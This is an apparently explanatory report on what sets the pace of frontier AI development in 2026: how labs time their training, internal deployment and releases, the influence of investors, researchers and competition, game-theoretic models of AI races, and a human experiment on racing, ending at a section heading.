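# Who Sets the Pace of AI Development: Investors, Researchers, Executives and Competition

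## What "pace" means and who can change it

A handful of companies, usually called frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The pace of AI development is the speed at which the capability of their best models rises, including the models they don't sell. Critics have asked the labs to slow down since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on the largest experiments. In 2026 the labs' leaders began to ask for something similar. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described how the heads of the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday in September.

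If the heads of the labs want to go slower, the usual explanations for why they don't are investors who want growth, researchers who want to build, and rivals who will not wait. Any of these could be right, but "pace" covers several different decisions, and a pressure that affects one may not affect the others.

### The labs and how they train a model

OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models and is still a private company. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns), and its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs, makes Gemini and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook,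 also trains large models. The Chinese companies Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek are some way behind and release open models, which anyone may download and run.

All of them build models in roughly the same way. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the lab rewards the model for doing tasks well. During training, the lab saves snapshots of the model and tests them, and it keeps a version without safeguards for some tests. A lab could stop and wait at many points in this process.

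### Four decisions

A lab that wants to change its speed has four things to decide:

1. when to start training the next model;
2. when to let its own staff and systems use a new model, which is internal deployment;
3. when to open the model to customers or the public, which is release timing;
4. how much staff, computing power, money and calendar time to put into making the model less likely to do harm, which is safety investment.

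On November 30, 2026, Anthropic changed all four in one announcement, by different amounts. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on later ones. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and began moving more than 100 people into safety and security work.

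Press coverage conflated delaying training with delaying release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, led with the training delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the pause in releases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentioned a release in the headline and a training delay in the text. None of these accounts is exactly wrong, but the difference matters a good deal. Starting pretraining later delays everything that depends on the new model, including its use in research, whereas a lab can withhold a finished model from customers without slowing its research.

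A company can build a model and use it internally without making it generally available, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very strong. It arranged a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first before wide internal use, and gave its staff an early version on February 24, 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available and would instead offer it to a small set of partners for defensive work. Anthropic chose this restriction even though its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs, did not require it.

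Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, describes wide use of the model inside the company, across research and development, model training and security. The company also kept launching other products. Nine days later, it released a weaker model and acknowledged that it was weaker, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic did not say until May 28 that its safeguards had improved enough for models of this strength to go to all customers, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Anthropic's researchers therefore had a tool for three months that most of its customers did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimated that the improvement over the previous best model was equal to several ordinary release cycles.

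A similar but less dramatic case came in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used a model heavily for coding and data generation but had no plans to sell it. The company described the model as one of many exploratory versions it trains during normal research. It was not slowing development broadly.

*国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Anthropic's August estimate that AI had clearly accelerated the company's research and development but had not yet doubled its speed. On a test of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research, Model 2 scored 62.8% and the publicly available Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thought that a system able to replace its technical staff would need to score at least 85%.

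Even a modest effect compounds if each model helps to build the next. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that, for this reason, a lab's internal use of a model helps determine which products exist later, and when. Outsiders can learn about a publicly released model from users, the press and competitors, but they learn about internal use only what the company chooses to disclose. California law requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use but, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), does not specify what information about that use a lab should disclose. Release dates are the easiest thing to count, but they are therefore a fairly poor guide to pace.

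In this report, racing means developing AI as fast as possible because rivals may otherwise get ahead, and pacing means developing it more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. He is explicit that this does not mean a halt to training.

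### Three channels, and what competition does to them

Investors supply the capital, and they can refuse the next round of funding or sell their shares. Ortutay noted that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, the largest listing on record. A company that needs that much money has to care what its investors expect. Investors can affect a release date without naming one, because executives know they will have to raise money again.

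Researchers supply scarce labour and can take it elsewhere. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this affects rival companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, and Amodei has watched it for years, but he is also recruiting these candidates himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to cite whatever Anthropic values, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about.

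Executives and boards have the authority to decide, although the legal arrangements differ between labs. They can also decide against their own commercial interest. Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that this sometimes happens but says that sometimes it does not, and that the company has at times been forced into decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside. This makes it hard to infer motives from decisions.

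Competition is better understood as a force acting on investors, researchers and executives than as a fourth influence beside them, though it is often listed that way. OpenAI has no seat on Anthropic's board, and can bring forward an Anthropic launch only by changing what someone at Anthropic, or someone funding it, wants to do.

This happens in each channel. In the meetings before Anthropic's listing, 吕 reports, investors pressed the company about Chinese open models. They had reason to, because on the day Anthropic published its August risk report, Zhipu released a model whose coding ability came close to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes "intense competitive pressure"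 as their reason for not asking their own employers to go first. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Competition does not always push labs to move faster. Labs compete for recruits as well as customers, and if the recruits care about safety, a lab may have to spend more on it to hire them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that while the leading company has the most influence over the others, it accelerates the whole field by staying in the lead.

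Governments can also change the pace by restricting a launch or requiring tests before one. They are outside the three channels, though the prospect of a new law affects everyone in them.

### Why it is hard to tell the pressures apart

Suppose an AI lab's rival launches a strong model on Monday. By Friday, investors have asked the lab's management what it plans to do, engineers have compared the new model with their own, and the chief executive has moved the next release two weeks earlier. Who was responsible for the change in schedule?

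A little algebra shows why the question has no easy answer. Let *D* be the number of days by which the lab brings its release forward, and let *I*, *R* and *E* be the changes in pressure from investors, from researchers and from the executives' own judgement. In the simplest case

*D* = *aI* + *bR* + *cE*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* measure how much each pressure counts. Now let the rival's launch have strength *L*, and let it move all three pressures together, so that *I* = *pL*, *R* = *qL* and *E* = *rL*. Then

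*D* = (*ap* + *bq* + *cr*)*L*.

Observing launches reveals only the total in the brackets. Investors might account for all of it or none of it, and the launch dates would fit both explanations equally well, however many we observed. Economists call this an identification problem.

In practice the situation is worse, because the three pressures also affect one another. If a chief executive hurries because she knows investors will ask next week, the minutes will record her decision to hurry but not the investors' influence on it.

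The September weekend illustrates this. Amodei published his essay at ten in the morning, Musk agreed an hour later, Altman at half past twelve and Hassabis at seven in the evening. Berkowitz reports that legislators were by then looking for ways to crack down, with midterm elections 51 days off. News also came that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. That may well be true, but SpaceX's shares had plunged after its own listing, which 吕 counts among the things worrying AI investors that summer, so a cautious company might have waited anyway.

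Anthropic's shares rose about 7% in November after it announced the training delay, but this is also unclear evidence that investors did not mind the delay. Nolan reports rumours over the preceding weekend, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A trader who believed them had another reason to buy.

A case in which only one pressure changed would settle the matter. A stock market listing comes close in principle, because the investors change on a known date while the staff, executives and rivals stay the same. Anthropic's listing could have been such a case, but in the same month the company declared that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own warning threshold, and eleven days after the listing it postponed pretraining. The sudden departure of a chief executive would similarly test the executives' influence,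 provided that the board had not dismissed them over the pace itself.

Clean cases are rare, so we have to use the closest evidence available. A formal model can hold every pressure but one fixed, but its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions. An experiment can isolate the effect of a pressure by assigning it at random, but the participants are not running a lab. Other industries offer evidence from real firms under real deadlines, sometimes with dates that nobody involved chose. An event study measures how far a share price moved on a piece of news beyond what the whole market would predict. It can narrow the window to a day or less, but it captures the investors' reaction and not whether the lab then did anything about it. Unlike these sources, internal documents and sworn testimony may show who spoke first and what reasons people gave one another before they had to give any to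 the public. Surveys and open letters record what researchers want, not what they get. Counts of the days between releases cover every lab, but they cannot separate one pressure from another, and they miss the models that never came out.

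## What formal models say about when competing labs race and when they slow down

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game-theoretic model of an AI race specifies the labs, what each can do and what each wants. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no lab can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. In most models of AI races, all the labs would do better if they all went more slowly, but racing is the equilibrium because no lab would gain by slowing down alone. The models differ on how dangerous the race must be, and what the labs must know about one another, before one would.

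### Cutting safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

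A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. This is less odd than it sounds, since a lab may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its precautions by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team is then better off by *e* than if a rival had won. Against this, the team adds *ε* of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

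*s* = *μ*/(*en*), and a probability of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

This holds while *μ* is smaller than *en*. Above that point every team takes full precautions.

When *μ*, which measures how widely skill varies between teams, is 1 and enmity is full, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60% risk. A larger *μ* also lowers the risk, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when skill varies widely.

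More surprisingly, giving teams more information can increase the risk. With two fully hostile teams and *μ* = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If each knows only its own, the risk is about 33%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. If both know both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because the stronger team can see when its rival is close and cuts its precautions in those cases.

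Adding more teams can lower the risk. When each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and just over 1% for five.

Each team in this model moves only once, so it cannot respond when another cuts corners or slow down on condition that another does. Frontier labs, however, face the same few rivals repeatedly, a point that later models emphasize.

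*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms as dividing a budget rather than choosing precautions. The firms are racing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

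Above a critical number of firms, they also expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but below the same cutoff they can also make it safer, because firms under less pressure spend some of them on safety.

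Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. If the catastrophe would harm both countries no matter which one caused it, it doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting, which then depends only on the fear of coming second. Another version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), treats safety testing as an "alignment tax" on speed and cites labs that closed their safety teams as evidence that developers are minimising this tax. That evidence is weak, since a company can close a team for many reasons.

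The cancellation also holds only if one player's restraint leaves the total risk unchanged. A lab gains something by holding back if the risk depends partly on what each lab does, or if a rival slows down in response. Bueno de Mesquita et al. find that a firm able to commit credibly to a slower and safer course should see its competitors slow down too. They also conclude that a firm may ask for regulation of the whole industry because common constraints would relieve it of pressure to sacrifice safety.

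### Two forces that make three labs race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how much faster three labs go when they compete during what forecasters call takeoff. This period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research stays at 5%, and the lab chooses the share for capability research. The danger is modeled as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate rises with the models' capability and the speed at which they improve, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. When development is slower, labs know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they spend more months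 at each level. With Gan's numbers, the extra safety knowledge outweighs the extra time, so delay reduces risk.

Delay is also harder to achieve than one might expect, because computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the labs do. If *x* is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, takeoff lasts *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

At *x* = 50% this gives 18 months. Halving research to 25% adds only about four.

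If a common rule made all three labs take one month longer, they would count the whole reduction in hazard, and their only cost would be receiving their profits later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The commercial prize for leading the market would not affect the decision, since one of them will win it anyway. Another month is therefore worth taking as long as it removes more than 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard.

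A lab acting alone sees the month differently, for two reasons. Slowing down makes all three labs safer, but the lab counts only its own third of that benefit. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The other reason is the contest for the prize. In Gan's version a lead helps without settling the matter: a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55% instead of one third. With *N* labs, the hazard reduction that would persuade a racing lab to accept another month is

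*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. Three labs with *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5 give 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the figure under the common rule.

| Three labs, with a 75% risk at full speed | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
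|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces at work | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only (each lab counts all the hazard it adds) | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only (speed wins no prize) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69-month result depends on a research share of 0.06%, which is nearly a halt. Capability still advances mainly because the computers keep growing. If the common rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, its best result is 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

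Gan's headline result is that the contest between labs accounts for over nine tenths of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. This holds if the contest is removed first, which cuts the risk from 75% to 12% and leaves only six percentage points for the hazard externality. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize, so removing either force alone closes most of the gap.

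Gan also did not measure how strongly a lead improves a lab's chances in the real market. The paper assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets *κ* at the value that makes them do so. It therefore shows only that if labs raced that hard despite so much danger, impatience and the hazard externality could not fully explain it, and something like a contest would have to account for the rest.

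The 75% danger figure is also an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan reports a second set of results using 25%.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| How much of the gap the contest explains if removed before the hazard externality | 91% | 69% |
| How much it explains if removed after the hazard externality | 39% | 20% |
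| Mean of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

In the lower case, the hazard externality is on average the more important of the two. Below about 12%, the danger is so small that impatience and the hazard externality would push labs past the assumed speed even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates between 5% and 10%, but these are not strictly comparable with Gan's figure, which, unlike them, assumes a takeoff at full speed. Still, how much competition matters in this model depends heavily on this probability, which nobody knows.

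One lab's restraint achieves little in either case, and Gan gives figures for the higher one. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, because each would still gain by getting ahead of the other. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, since any of them would profit from breaking it. If a lab holds back only slightly, its rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and speed up when it is small. These results are less hopeful than what Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found about credible commitments, though in both papers rivals may respond in kind.

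In Gan's model, spending more on safety does not slow the race. When every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the labs move all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%. Requirements that raise safety effort but don't limit speed, like the audits in the White House accord of September 2026, can therefore make the race less dangerous without slowing it.

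The number of labs also matters. Two labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and take almost 28 months to finish, while four would put in 95% and finish in under 15 months. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

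The most surprising result in Gan's model is that labs that immediately publish all their findings slow down to the pace of the common rule, even though each can build on the others' discoveries. They have no race to win because no lab can get ahead. They also work from a single shared frontier, so each lab's research raises a common hazard, and each lab is exposed to all of the hazard it adds.

Gan's result requires publication to be complete and immediate. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, and keeping research private restores the reason to race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same papers and need not publish their own. Existing open models meet few of these conditions. A company that posts its weights after finishing a model has kept its lead for as long as training took, so the result is little help in judging whether such releases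 slow anyone down.

### When restraint pays

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. The firms in their model can change speed at any moment and react to each other, whereas Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between the two. Both firms risk losing all future profits, but only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. If that firm is already ahead, a pause doesn't end the danger until safety research catches up with the existing models. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's, so if both advance at full speed, profits grow at *α* − *β*.

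The constant-hazard case can be worked by hand. Suppose two level firms start exactly at the safety line and safety advances at half of top speed (*g* = 0.5). If joint progress at full speed raises each firm's profits by 10% a year, progress at half speed raises them by 5%. The firms discount the future at rate *r*, and *λ* is the yearly hazard of being ahead of safety.

If both race forever, profits grow at 10% and lose value at *r* + *λ*. Each dollar of current yearly profit is then worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − 0.10). If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at 5% and face no hazard, so each dollar is worth 1/(*r* − 0.05). Pacing pays at least as well when

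*r* − 0.05 ≤ *r* + *λ* − 0.10, that is, when *λ* ≥ 0.05.

The threshold is a hazard of 5% a year, which adds up to a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. Two firms that cared only about their profits would knowingly accept any hazard below the threshold. In general, the threshold is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the growth in profits that the firms give up by slowing to the pace of safety research. They would accept less risk if safety research moved faster. At *g* = 0.8 the threshold drops to 2%, because the firms then give up very little growth by slowing down.

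This calculation shows when pacing has the higher payoff, but the firms may still race, because racing is also an equilibrium for a wide range of hazards. That range ends at a second threshold, (1 − *g*)*α*. If a firm's own progress raises its profits by 30% and its rival's progress lowers them by 20%, joint progress still raises profits by 10%, as in the example, and the second threshold is 15% a year.

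Below 5%, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing, because each would do better by racing regardless of what the other did. Between 5% and 15%, the firms can end up either pacing together or racing. Each would prefer that both pace, but will race if it expects its rival to. In one numerical case from the paper, a leader that tries slowing down against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 per unit of starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This loss is small but enough to deter a rational firm from trying.

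Above 15%, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a lead can then gain by holding at the safety line for a while, even against a rival that always races. Only a leader can gain this way, because when the firms are level and one races, the other's pause does not change the danger.

A firm also has to start pacing its development early enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, firms pause when their capabilities are somewhat ahead of safety but keep racing when they are far ahead, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and would be dangerous too. With a hazard of 8% a year, a discount rate of 15% and the other numbers as before, two equally advanced firms would wait for safety only if it could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they would do better to continue, even though both would have preferred never to get so far ahead.

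The two models give opposite results for the effect of better safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety favours pacing. In Gan's, more productive safety research makes the labs race faster, and the added speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. Gan's labs are never entirely safe, and they speed up because better methods make each increment of speed less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are in no danger while they stay behind a certain line, and when safety progress moves that line forward faster, they give up less by staying behind it. Which model is closer to AI depends on whether safety work can ever certify a system as safe enough or can only reduce the odds of disaster, and neither paper settles that.

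### Seeing what the rival does

Under joint pacing, each firm holds back because it expects that if it raced, the other would start racing too. This threat works only if the other firm would find out in time. But labs use their best models internally before anyone outside sees them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly switches to full speed builds up a lead during the delay, and keeps that lead once its rival notices and begins to race. A longer delay makes switching secretly more tempting. Their formula gives the longest delay at which the firms can sustain pacing for each level of hazard. In the example above, with *α* = 30%, *β* = 20% and a discount rate of 15%, that is six months if the hazard is 5.5% a year, about one year at 6%, and about three years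 at 8%. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the case for pacing is only just strong enough. If the hazard is above the second threshold, the firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay.

They suggest letting outsiders see unreleased models, for example by placing evaluators such as METR, an independent testing organisation, inside the labs. This shortens the delay without requiring any lab to publish its research. A lab might even want such evaluators, because a rival that can verify the lab's restraint has less reason to race.

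Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had examined a version in which a firm that stops can never start again. The hazard in their model comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, the race always ends by the point where the profit from pulling slightly ahead of an equally advanced rival no longer justifies the hazard. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

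When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first is worse off because its rival keeps improving and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If news is slow enough, no firm will take that risk and racing forever becomes self-sustaining, which in this model makes disaster certain. The critical rate of news arrival is *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*). In the paper's example, *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, which gives 1/15. If these are yearly rates, cooperation fails only when news takes more than fifteen years on average to arrive.

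No AI lab could hide a halt for that long. The limit is so long partly because the example assumes an extreme hazard, with a disaster expected within about a year, but even at the lowest hazard the example allows, the limit is still five years. A delay in learning that a rival has stopped therefore looks like a minor obstacle by itself. But the model assumes that every report is true. A real lab could announce a halt and keep training, so its rivals would have to decide whether to believe it.

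The paper comes closer to that problem when it lets each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between about 9% and 17%, the firms may stop at once or may race forever. Above 17%, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the chance falls sharply as their trust in each other increases. These thresholds are low because the high hazard makes disaster almost certain if the race continues. Even a small chance that the rival will follow therefore makes stopping worthwhile.

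Faster monitoring helps a firm that is willing to stop first, since a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for each other, neither stops. At one level of trust in the example, speeding up monitoring at first eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and cooperation returns only when monitoring is much faster.

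These findings differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, because competitors receive different kinds of information in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how close the race is before making a single, final choice, and a team that knows it is nearly level has a strong incentive to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what the other is doing while they can still respond. A leaderboard showing that two labs are level provides the first kind of information, while an evaluator's confirmation that a lab has not started its next training run provides the second. Transparency about capabilities and about restraint could therefore have opposite effects on the same two companies.

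### Choosing a release date

Almost all of this theory is about how fast labs do research. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, instead models when two firms release a finished product to customers. An AI model improves the longer its developer works on it, but at a declining rate, and the firm that releases first takes more than half of the market. A firm without a rival would wait until the gain from further improvement no longer covered the cost of delay. With a rival, each firm wants to release just before the other, which moves the first release earlier until releasing first at that date is worth no more than releasing second later.

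The effect can be large even when the advantage of being first is modest. Suppose quality approaches its maximum along the curve 1 − e^(−*t*), with *t* in years, and the discount rate is 10%. A single firm would release after 2.4 years, at 91% of maximum quality. If there are two firms and the first to release takes 60% of the market, Qi's formula predicts a release after about 0.7 years, at 51% of maximum quality.

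Qi then finds that a mandatory waiting period backfires. Firms announce their models earlier by the length of the wait, so release dates don't change and customers receive worse products. In the example, a six-month wait would reduce quality from 51% to about 20%. A minimum quality standard works better, because a firm gains nothing by finishing before its model meets the standard.

This result depends on two assumptions that fit AI badly. The first is that development stops when the wait begins, as it does for a drug under review. A lab could use the time to improve its filters and safeguards even if the model itself stayed the same. The second is that better models are always safer. Making fewer mistakes may make a chatbot safer, but Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was too capable. For such a model, more development might increase the harm from release, and Qi's argument against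 waiting periods would not apply. The effect of the first-mover advantage on release dates does not depend on either assumption, and it is probably the part of the paper most relevant to the labs.

### Whose payoff is it?

Each of these models treats a firm, team or country as a single decision-maker with one set of goals. For firms, the goal is usually profit. None of the models separates shareholders, executives and staff, so none can show which of them is responsible when a lab races. These groups would probably disagree about several of the quantities in the equations.

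One is the discount rate, which is higher for a fund that wants its money back in five years than for a founder who hopes to run the company for thirty. In the constant-hazard example, it doesn't affect the threshold, because *r* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. If the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, patience favours pacing, since a patient firm gives more weight to the worse years to come. In Gan's formula, raising the discount rate from 3% to 10% a year would raise a hurdle of about eight percentage points by less than two. These models suggest that impatient investors would speed up a lab more through their view of what leadership is worth than through their impatience.

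The value of winning is harder to assign to any one group. Shareholders would receive most of the commercial gains. Researchers may care more about being the first to discover something, and an executive about being in charge when it happens. Enmity (*e*) in Armstrong and colleagues' model is as much a feeling as a financial interest, so two chief executives who dislike each other could have a high *e* even if their shareholders own stock in both companies.

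Players also differ in what they would lose in a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, a disaster only ends the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also counted the losses to everyone else. An employee, who might or might not survive the disaster, has more at stake than a salary, and an investor with shares in every AI company bears more of the shared risk than any one of those companies does. A model with separate players inside each firm would need to specify who can overrule whom, and how. It would also need to allow for mistakes, since people do not always find the equilibrium. Experiments with races of this kind can test whether they do.

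## Experiments in which people and language models run an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete in a simplified race and recorded when participants chose speed over safety. They recruited the participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. Each participant represented a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

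### The rules, and one race by hand

In every round, both players choose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Unsafe also pays more in that round, whatever the rival does. The table shows a player's own pay, in units worth two pence each.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
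| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, and after every later one, the race ends with a probability of 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 units, and tied players get 50 each. A winner or tied player may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser cannot suffer a setback, and so keeps what they earned in each round.

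Here is a five-round race between companies A and B:

| Round | A | B | A's pay | B's pay | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |

B wins and has 108.4 units. The maximum risk is 60% and B chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36% chance of losing everything. Its expected earnings are therefore 69.4 units. A keeps 6.6 units.

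B's best move in round 5, the last round, depended on A's move. A played Unsafe, so if B had played Safe, the two would have tied and B could have expected only 43.3. If A had played Safe, B would have won with either move, but would have done better with Safe (81.6) than with Unsafe (69.6). In a real game B would not know that round 5 was the last, but the prize is so much larger than the pay for any one round that the same reasoning applies whenever the race is close.

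Over a whole race, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61.2 each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27.2 if it is 60%, and 6.8 if it is 90%. Unsafe is therefore the better choice for both players when the maximum risk is 10%.

### What people did

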